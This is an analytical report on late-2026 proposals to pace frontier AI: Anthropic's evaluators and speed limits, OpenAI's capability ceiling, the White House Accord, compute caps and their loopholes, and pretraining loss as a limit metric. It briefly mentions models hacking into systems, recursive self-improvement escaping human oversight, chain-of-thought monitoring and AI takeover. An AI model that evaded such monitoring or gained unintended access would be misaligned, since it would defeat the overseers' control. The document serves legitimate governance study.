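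1. Every frontier company takes in embedded evaluators. They verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help to assess the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's own employees. Anthropic promised to take this step on its own and asked governments to require it of the others.
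2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some of this coordination is legally difficult for competitors, so it needs help from governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other complies. In November Amodei specified that the United States should seek cooperation with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls.

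The proposal's meaning depends largely on the word "unchecked". Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. On that reading, a developer may move quickly as long as its safety work keeps up, and the permitted pace rises if AI speeds up safety research too. This makes the proposal easier for companies to accept than a fixed cap, but it also relies heavily on the evaluators' judgement of how much safety work is enough.

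Amodei wants a slowdown now, although he saw little point in one before. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Amodei argues that researchers could have done little with the time, because the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. Slowing down to study their alignment, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models, however, misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to advance alignment.

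This argument is persuasive for laboratory research, since it is hard to study deception in a model that can't deceive. It is less persuasive for slower kinds of preparation. The 2023 letter called on developers to spend the pause writing shared safety protocols and working with policymakers on governance, and neither job required a more capable model. Amodei complained in June that legislation moves far too slowly for the technology, and in September he listed more time for public deliberation as a benefit of pacing. Time gained in 2023 would have helped with both legislation and deliberation. His best reply is probably the one he gave in June, that rules written before the dangers were visible might have targeted the wrong ones.

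In November Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed developers could build powerful AI safely, but only Anthropic can say when that condition is met.

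*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and the AI developer xAI, responded favourably to the September plan. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom but doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A rule that held every company to the same pace would tend to preserve their existing ranking. Amodei presents something close to this as a merit, writing that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without losing commercial advantage. The favourable responses from the heads of two companies trailing Anthropic are weak evidence against the suspicion that the plan serves only the leader, since praising an essay doesn't commit either company to anything.

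### Anthropic in November: principles for a law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei put much of this into an early outline for legislation, with five principles:

1. risk assessment requirements;
2. testing and auditing;
3. embedded evaluators;
4. speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement;
5. pacing the frontier of AI.

The first two principles continue the transparency laws and the June plan, and the third would require Anthropic's competitors to do what it has already promised to do. The fourth and fifth go beyond the June plan. They overlap, but pacing the frontier would cover progress from any source, while a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would do little about progress that came from buying more chips. A waiting period is one form the fourth principle could take.

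Amodei regards the five as a minimum. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, he argues that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. The alternative is preemption, in which a federal law stops states from making their own. Amodei had publicly fought a 2025 attempt to preempt state laws without setting any federal safety rules. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with every AI regulation. Otherwise a company could follow the rules and still ignore a danger that legislators had not foreseen. He does not think liability alone is enough, and Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

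Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree about Anthropic's strategy. Amodei calls it a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to copy it. He admits that this works better when Anthropic leads, and that leading also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz considers the safety standard at the top of this race "woefully inadequate" and so not worth the extra speed. He also points to Amodei's concession that the method still works to some extent from second place. The dispute depends on how much influence Anthropic would lose by falling back. Amodei says the difference is real but doesn't estimate its size, so his case for staying in front while asking everyone to slow down rests largely on his judgement.

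### OpenAI's ceiling

OpenAI's proposal of 30 November starts from a different worry. Altman and Brockman consider AI from commercial, national and human perspectives. They argue that competition between companies speeds up progress, widens choice and keeps power from concentrating in a few hands, and that the strongest systems matter more and more to each country. These commercial and national perspectives give little reason to hold back. The case for limits comes from the human perspective, the wish to keep people in control of their own future.

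Amodei wants time to make AI safe. Altman and Brockman add that safety in this sense might not be enough, because even if AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Suppose a well-meaning system recommends a new design for a country's power grid, and no engineer can follow the reasoning even with months to study it. The officials who approve the design would have only formal control, however good the system's intentions. Limiting how far the system may surpass the engineers could change that.

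OpenAI proposes two principles for shared standards. The first would set "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", as Downes quotes it. The second would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they went beyond each of a series of capability thresholds. The first threshold would depend on monitorability, with perplexity as the suggested measure.

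The first principle sets a limit that should hold even if a developer shows that its safeguards work, whereas the second lets the developer proceed at each stage once it has shown this. But Faisal reports that the limits could loosen over time, as human capabilities and confidence in safety, security and alignment techniques grow. If better safeguards can raise the limit, the first principle becomes more like the second, and Downes's complaint that the proposal contains no limits is stronger. Loosening the limits is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own argument that even perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control. If that is right, confidence in alignment is not a sufficient reason to let AI become smarter.

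That leaves the growth of human capabilities, which depends on whether "people" includes people using AI. A person with a chess program plays about as well as the program, so a limit relative to the assisted player would hardly restrain the program. A limit relative to people without AI would be much stricter, and it would loosen only as fast as education or medicine could improve human minds. OpenAI has not chosen between these, and the choice could matter more than the number it eventually sets for the limit.

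The proposal still doesn't give a number, name an enforcer or set a date by which companies should agree. In 2023 Altman and Brockman had at least described an international authority with powers of inspection. The new text's firmest sentence, as Faisal quotes it, states an intention. It reads "We would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control, and says every frontier lab should be willing to commit to the same. This resembles Amodei's statement that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible. Each company would decide for itself whether its condition for giving up its main project had been met.

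### The White House Accord

Between the September and November essays, Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, which contains no limit on capability or speed. The accord is two pages long, one of them signatures, and is also called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train frontier models. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the White House pledge of 2023, did not sign the accord. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" in the title means AI in general.

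Mascellino describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack into systems or gain access in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the faults they find.
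3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

Banks organise their risk controls in much the same way. If the first team misses a fault or chooses not to report it, two more groups can still find it and tell the board. The first layer also applies during training, unlike the June plan's power to block deployment. But an auditor can only judge whether the controls work as the company designed them to. If the controls permit the company to train a dangerous model quickly, it can do so and still pass even a perfect audit.

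The September text had no dates, but in early December the companies agreed on some with the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and it will aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they would audit against, and there is no deadline for finishing the audits. Still, outsiders can check on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor, whereas they had no way to check most clauses in the 2023 pledge.

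Amodei writes that the accord "advocated similar steps across the industry" after he proposed embedded evaluators. That seems to overstate the similarity. An external auditor may visit once a year and read what the company provides, while he had asked for evaluators inside the company with ongoing access like an employee's. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, which could narrow the difference.

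Mascellino reports that the accord includes a statement that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Signing required little of a company that believes the industry must slow down, and it did little to bring a slowdown closer.

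### Where the proposals differ

| Proposal | Whom does it bind? | What must they do? | What sets it off? | Which measurement decides? | Who checks? | What follows a breach? | What is the way out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | Developers of large models, once it is law | Pass outside tests, protect weights, report incidents | A threshold of training compute | Tests for four dangers | A government agency or authorised private testers | The government can block deployment | Smaller models are exempt |
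| Anthropic, September | Anthropic at first; later its rivals, then other countries | Take in evaluators; agree on standards and a limit on pace | Step one applies at once; the others need agreement | Evaluators' judgement of models and training | Embedded evaluators | Evaluators report incidents | Later steps wait for rivals and governments |
| Anthropic, November | Frontier developers, once it is law | Assess risks, accept audits and evaluators, keep to speed limits | For the speed limits, the approach of full recursive self-improvement | Risk assessments and tests | Auditors and embedded evaluators | Companies stay liable for harm even if they comply | No duty until a legislature acts |
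| OpenAI, November | Frontier developers, if they agree | Stay under a capability limit; show safeguards before each threshold | Successive thresholds, monitorability first | Perplexity, as a suggestion | Nobody named | Nothing | Limits loosen as safeguards and people improve |
| White House Accord, September | Six companies | Set up controls, an internal team, an audit and a board committee | Training or deploying a frontier model; dates from December | Each company's internal standards | Internal team, external auditor and board committee | Nothing in law | The pledge is voluntary |

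The proposals differ most in what they restrain. Anthropic's June plan would keep a dangerous model off the market, while its later plans would slow the arrival of the next model. OpenAI's would limit how far any model may surpass people. The accord doesn't directly restrain any of these.

A toy calculation shows the difference between a speed limit and a ceiling. Suppose a model scores 100 on a capability index and the score doubles every six months. A ceiling of 400 changes nothing for the first year and then stops all progress. A speed limit of one doubling a year slows progress from the start, so the model takes two years to reach 400, but after four years it scores 1,600 and is still improving. The speed limit helps more if the danger is that safety research cannot keep up. But if the danger is that people lose control of anything far smarter than themselves, a speed limit only postpones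 the problem, while a ceiling may still prevent it even if it takes effect late.

The companies also disagree about who should make the final decision. Amodei wants government to have the power to overrule a developer, at least for the four dangers. OpenAI's November proposal relies on agreement among the developers, and the accord leaves each company's board in charge. A company that accepted all of these would face several sets of checks, but someone outside the company could stop it only under a law like the one Anthropic proposes.

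## Could a limit on the growth of computing power work?

Compute was the first thing OpenAI proposed to limit, and it is still the easiest input to AI development to count. A developer can calculate the number of operations in a training run by multiplying the number of chips by the rate at which each one works and by the running time. If 100,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly the rate of an Nvidia H100 in practice, they perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days.

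A developer knows how much computing power a training run will use before it begins, because it has to reserve the chips. A regulator could therefore refuse permission for a run before a dangerous model exists, whereas a model's abilities can be tested only after it has been at least partly trained. The largest sites are also hard to hide. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its biggest run so far, on more than 100,000 processors at one site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A data centre that draws a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes, takes about two years to build, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry.

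Smaller runs are much easier to miss. The world's AI chips are now equivalent to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so the 100,000 in the example are 0.5% of the total. Epoch also estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together use less than half of the world's supply, so a cap on only those five would leave most of it uncapped.

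### What a cap could apply to

A cap on a single training run bans training a model with more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed a very strict version as part of an international agreement to halt work on superintelligence. Its proposal would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and oversight for runs above 10^22, according to *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026). It would also ban post-training runs (reinforcement learning and other stages after pretraining) above 10^23.

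A cap on yearly growth lets training runs grow by no more than a set factor each year. OpenAI suggested such a cap in 2023 but never specified whether it would apply to the compute used in the largest run or to all the compute a company uses leading up to that run.

A cap on research compute would cover failed experiments and the generation of training data as well as final training runs. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, GPT-5's final training run took less compute than GPT-4.5's. But OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. An inspector who looked only at the two final runs would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI was slowing down.

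### How fast compute and efficiency have grown

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, a total of roughly 10,000-fold, according to the November 2026 update of Epoch AI's dashboard. Elsewhere, Epoch AI gives a range of fourfold to sixfold a year. At fivefold a year, compute would have grown more than 400-fold between OpenAI's February 2023 proposal and December 2026.

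The largest known runs have grown much more slowly than that. GPT-4, which OpenAI released a month after the proposal, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP by outside estimates. GPT-6 Astra took about 9.4 × 10^26, the highest estimate for any model, according to Our World in Data, a research publisher that uses Epoch's database. This is a 47-fold increase in three and a half years, or about threefold a year. The previous record that Epoch listed was xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26. Between Grok 4 and Astra the record grew only about 1.7-fold a year, so a cap of twofold a year would not have affected that growth. These estimates are rough, and about half of the notable models in the database, including many of the newest leading ones, have no figure.

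The companies' total use of compute has kept growing quickly. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute has been rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. Part of this spending pays for serving customers. The supply of chips may also limit growth, since Epoch finds that the computing power sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, training compute can't keep growing fivefold a year unless training runs get longer or use an ever larger share of the chips.

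Growth in algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure. The usual figure of threefold a year comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which found that the compute needed to reach a given performance in pretraining halved about every eight months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reached the same figure from prices. It measured how fast the price of a given test score fell among open models, whose weights anyone can download, and divided out the effect of cheaper hardware.

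More recent estimates are higher. In February 2026 Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of about tenfold a year for all stages of training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The range is wide because companies rarely publish their training compute, most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, and there is almost no public data on post-training compute. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher figure, but for matching abilities that some model already has. A developer that is catching up can train on a stronger model's answers, which the leader cannot do.

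### What a growth cap would buy

Effective compute grows through increases in both compute and efficiency, and a cap on compute slows only the first. If compute grows by a factor of c each year and efficiency by a factor of e, effective compute takes ln N ÷ ln(c × e) years to grow N-fold.

If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, and a 1,000-fold gain takes about 2.6 years. If a cap limits compute growth to twofold a year, effective compute grows sixfold a year and the same gain takes about 3.9 years, which is 1.3 years longer.

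With Epoch's newer best guess of tenfold for efficiency, the same cap provides a delay of only about six months. The table shows how many years a 1,000-fold gain would take across Epoch's range.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute grows 5-fold | Growth capped at 2-fold | Compute frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 3-fold | 2.6 | 3.9 | 6.3 |
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| 50-fold | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

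The result depends more on efficiency, which nobody can measure well, than on compute, which inspectors can count. Even the middle column may overstate the cap's effect, because it assumes that compute would otherwise grow fivefold. If compute would otherwise grow only threefold, as it has for record runs since 2023, then with tenfold efficiency gains the cap would cause a delay of about three months.

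The table, however, assumes that a cap on compute would not affect efficiency, which may be wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. Epoch reports that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Some inventions therefore improve efficiency more in larger training runs. If most efficiency gains are like this, slower growth in compute would also slow those gains, and a cap would provide more time than the table suggests.

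It is hard to say how much more, because the experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP. The paper extends their results to 10^23, which is still a thousandth of a 10^26 run. Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the effect is probably small. Davidson guesses that companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, too short a time for compute to grow much, so most of the progress they record would have come without bigger runs. Only the companies have the data to test this, and Davidson asks them to publish it.

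### Ways around a cap

Better algorithms are the most important way around a cap on training runs, but there are others. A cap that counted only pretraining would give developers a reason to move their compute into reinforcement learning. This is fairly easy to fix, because reinforcement learning uses the same chips and an inspector can add its operations to the total.

Compute used to run a model after training is harder to deal with. A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, and up to a point, writing more improves its answers. Ord argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that shifting compute from pretraining to running models could profoundly affect governance. If a small model could match a large one just by reasoning for longer, a cap on training compute would achieve little.

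Ruiloba Portilla tested this idea on published scores. On a set of difficult science questions, models trained with a tenth of the compute needed 1.6 million tokens to match a score that larger models reached with 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that, in general, cutting training compute by a factor of 10 means using about 25 times (1.4 orders of magnitude) more compute to run the model. The two token counts differ only by a factor of 14, and the gap in operations may be smaller, since a smaller model usually uses less compute per token. But in every period the gains from using more tokens levelled off, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens, so longer thinking can replace only a limited amount of training compute.

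This is less reassuring inside a company, where a developer can run its best model at great expense, keep the best solutions, and train the next model on them. Ruiloba Portilla found no direct evidence of such a loop in the public data but estimates that the cost of running one standard set of tests has fallen 73-fold a year, which would make the loop much cheaper. A cap on training runs would not count the operations that generated the solutions.

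A developer could also split one large training run into several by stopping just below the limit, saving the weights, and later resuming under a new model name. The obvious remedy is to count every operation used to train a model and its predecessors. Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher", complicates this. Epoch gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for 3% of the compute. Counting the teacher's operations can put a harmless student that takes little compute to train over the limit from the start, but excluding them lets companies transfer a large model's abilities to a small one while staying under the limit.

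A cap on research compute avoids most of these problems because it adds up all the work, whichever run it belongs to. It also covers the experiments that produce better algorithms, which a cap on training runs doesn't limit. But it loses much of compute's appeal as a measure, because an inspector can count chips from outside the company but has to look inside to learn what each chip is doing.

### Most Claude models fall below the legal threshold

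On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that people overestimate how much compute the company uses. He said that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that some took much less, as the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. In March 2025 Anthropic had said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger (Willison, 2025).

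Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, went further in an article the same day, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it set no limit on the speed of its own research. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need a lot of it. If he is right, capping single runs at 10^26 FLOP would hardly slow the leaders, but capping research compute still could.

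The disclosure creates a problem for California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both use 10^26 FLOP to define the models they cover. Whether a law with this threshold still works depends on whether its duties apply to the company or to each model. One model above the threshold is enough to bring a company under the law, and Anthropic probably has one. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that McCandlish's word "most" allows for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to exceed the threshold. But duties that apply to each model would not cover the Claude models below it, however capable they are. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had already left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation.

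Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for models from large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. The lower threshold would soon be outdated too. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take 10^25 in a year. Even at threefold a year, that drop would take only about two years. Legislators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would extend the rules to more developers whose models are far from the frontier. McCandlish wants rules to consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the computing power used to train the model.

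backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters of chips, because smaller, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner. Nesov is less worried. By his guess, the newest efficiency gains are worth a factor of about three, so a model as capable as the first version of Fable 5 would still take about 10^26 FLOP. MIRI's proposed limit is a hundred times lower than that, which sounds like a comfortable margin, but at tenfold a year efficiency gains would use it up in two years.

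### Designs for slowing American companies

In August 2026, a week after AI company staff published their open letter, the forecasting group AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier*, which proposes four ways for the American government to slow frontier development. None of the four caps the size of a training run, but two restrict how companies divide their compute.

| Design | Rule | Where it slows progress most | Main weakness |
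|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | All compute in use serves outside customers | Immediately, at the current level | Companies could stockpile training data beforehand |
| Compute shares | At least 70% serves customers and 25% goes to published safety research | At lower levels of capability | Slows less later, when the danger is greater |
| Older models only | Only models at least nine months old may help with AI research | At higher levels of capability | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
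| Risk ceiling | Each company stays below a set level of risk | Wherever assessors find danger | Depends on the assessors' judgement |

The group would start with the pause if danger seemed close, replace it with either the compute shares or the rule on older models, and introduce the risk ceiling once there were assessors able to run it.

Under the compute shares, a company could use only 5% of its compute to make models more capable. It could cheat by labeling such work as safety research, and the group doubts that a regulator could reliably tell the two apart. The group would therefore require companies to publish the results of their safety research and nearly all of the code. A company that used its safety compute to improve its products would then pay for all the work but share the benefit with its competitors. However, researchers might keep their best methods out of safety experiments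 to avoid giving them away, so the group would begin with a share of about 5% for safety and raise it once the rules worked.

In November two members of the group published a simpler version, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). Companies would log every job on their chips, classify it and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would verify. The plan would then cap the share of compute that goes to capability research. In their example, a company starts with 64% of its compute in that category. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay by about a year the intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress driven by AI systems doing AI research. In a fuller version (Dean and Larsen, 2026), they say the loopholes that worry them most include computing done outside the company and capability research labelled as something else.

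A delay of a year is plausible, but it would not keep growing. Lowering research's share of compute from 64% to 15% cuts research compute by a factor of about four, and Anthropic's spending on compute grows fourfold in a year. After roughly a year, then, 15% of the larger total would equal 64% of today's. To slow a company for longer, a regulator would have to keep lowering the share or limit the growth of the total as well. Larsen and Dean accept that a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover and would use it to set up something more durable.

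AI Futures Project considers the risk ceiling the best design in principle, because it would let a company develop faster by choosing safer methods. The group suggests a limit of perhaps 1% existential risk a month for each company. With three companies at that limit, the combined risk reaches about 40% in 17 months. The group admits that this is enormously high compared with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. It proposes the figure because it estimates a 75% risk in its example of development at full speed. A legislature would struggle to pass a law permitting risks this high. A hostile government could also pressure the assessors to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder with a compute share that is the same for every company.

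The think tank IFP would shift compute away from automated AI research only after that research crossed a threshold for severe risk, so companies would lose nothing if the danger never came. The AI Futures Project's members disagree about whether to slow down sharply now, but they are confident that a sharp slowdown would be right once companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Their median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. They also think the United States could slow down alone for only about a year, because they estimate that China would catch up in that time if American development stopped.

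## Could the limit be set on a model's measured ability?

Under a cap on compute, models can still improve because algorithms keep getting better. The alternative is to set the limit on a model's measured ability. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed a measure for this purpose and published OpenAI's scores on it. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December with Anthropic's scores and three objections. Both want companies to share measurements, and Kaplan writes that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. They disagree about how far a limit can rely on one number from the first stage of training.

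### What the number means

Pachocki's measure is the loss of the pretrained model, also called cross-entropy loss, before any reinforcement learning. For a test text of N tokens, where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the correct token number i:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

perplexity = e^loss

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After "I", a model might give "really" a probability of 10%, then "like" 50% and "chocolate" 20%. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities (2.30, 0.69 and 1.61), which is 1.54, and the perplexity is about 4.6. If a better model gives "chocolate" 40%, the loss falls to 1.30 and the perplexity to 3.7.

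A good predictor can also compress text well, because the tokens it rates as likely can be given short codes. Dividing the loss by ln 2 gives the bits needed per token. A million tokens fit into about 179 kilobytes at a loss of 0.99 and about 137 kilobytes at 0.76. Even a modest saving like this can reflect a gain in ability, because a model learns the easy patterns first and the harder ones later. Predicting the next line of an unfamiliar program, for example, requires some grasp of what the program does.

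### OpenAI's figures and the proposed limits

OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its own source code that it had kept out of training. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists the values and the abilities that Pachocki associates with them. The perplexities in the table are calculated from the losses.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | What appeared, according to Pachocki |
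|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 | Usable chains of thought, the starting point for reasoning models |
| Recent models | Below 0.80 | Below 2.2 | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | About 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| None in the published data | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 2.0 | Further abilities that change the field, which he expects but cannot name |

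Pachocki recalls that soon after OpenAI switched to a model at about 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematical problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027, and he doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up.

He therefore proposes "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Companies would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specified milestone. The next limit would then apply. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or another model reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

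Pachocki prefers loss to ordinary benchmarks because models soon reach the top score on any fixed set of tasks, whereas the same loss scale has worked for years. A developer can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, according to 机器之心, so a limit could stop a model before it learns to act on its abilities. Ajeya Cotra of METR called loss "a natural metric to track and create limits around".

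Earlier research gives the idea some support. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that models of different sizes performed similarly on a range of tasks when their pretraining losses were equal. Some abilities appeared only once the loss had fallen below a certain level. But these models shared the same training text, tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and network design, all of which differ between competing companies.

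Developers can also know that new abilities will appear without knowing which ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, remarked that nobody had predicted where on OpenAI's curve each ability would appear. Pachocki matched the abilities to the losses afterwards, so he has little basis for saying that a loss of 0.70 is safe and 0.68 is not.

Nobody knows how low the loss can go, either. Some of any text is unpredictable, so the loss has a floor above zero. Suppose the floor for OpenAI's test code is 0.65. A fall from 0.99 to 0.97 would then remove about 6% of the avoidable error, while a fall from 0.70 to 0.68 would remove 40%. Limits set at equal intervals of loss would therefore permit larger advances as models approached the floor. Pachocki acknowledges this problem and accepts that loss does not measure what a model gains after pretraining.

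### Two curves on two scales

Kaplan published the losses of Anthropic's models from Claude 1 onwards. 机器之心 reports a loss of 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026. The loss is 0.237 for Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, and 0.225 for an unreleased model from November.

These figures can't be compared directly with OpenAI's, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that only the shapes of the curves can be compared. A direct comparison would put Claude 1 far ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, which has a loss of 0.761 and which OpenAI released more than three years later.

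The tokenizer alone can change the result greatly. Suppose one model treats "chocolate" as a single token and gives it a probability of 25%, for a loss of 1.39. Another model splits the word into "choc" and "olate". It gives the first piece 25% and is then certain of the second, so its average loss per token is 0.69. The two models predicted the word equally well, but the second has half the average loss. Dividing each model's total loss by the number of letters gives 0.15 for both.

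This problem may affect OpenAI's own curve. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI did not correct for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. If each new token covers more text, it is harder to predict, and the curve could understate the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI's test sample is small.

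The shapes of the curves suggest that both companies have sped up, OpenAI more than Anthropic. Cotra and Denain estimate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then. Anthropic's fell by about 0.02 a year between Claude 1 and Mythos Preview, then at a yearly rate of about 0.04 from April to November 2026. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled, while OpenAI's rose about sevenfold. This comparison is rough because it rests on a few models and depends on where one divides each curve.

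A shared test set would need text that no company had trained on or could obtain later. Code from one company would be a poor choice, because AI now writes most of the leading companies' code, and a model may predict text in its own style more easily. The set would have to be large and varied, so that training mostly on code gave a company no advantage over training mostly on prose. Everyone would have to measure loss per byte of text instead of per token, and give the model the same amount of preceding text, since more context makes prediction easier. A neutral party would have to run the test on each company's raw pretrained model, at an agreed point in training.

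Companies could start without any of this, each setting a limit on its own scale, but nobody could then tell whether a limit of 0.70 on OpenAI's scale was as strict as the limit Anthropic set on its scale.

### A loss limit would stop the weaker model first

Kaplan first objects that loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning. To show this, he uses Anthropic's internal capability index, which extends Epoch AI's public Epoch Capabilities Index. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* says the public index combined nearly 40 benchmarks when it launched. Anthropic's index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

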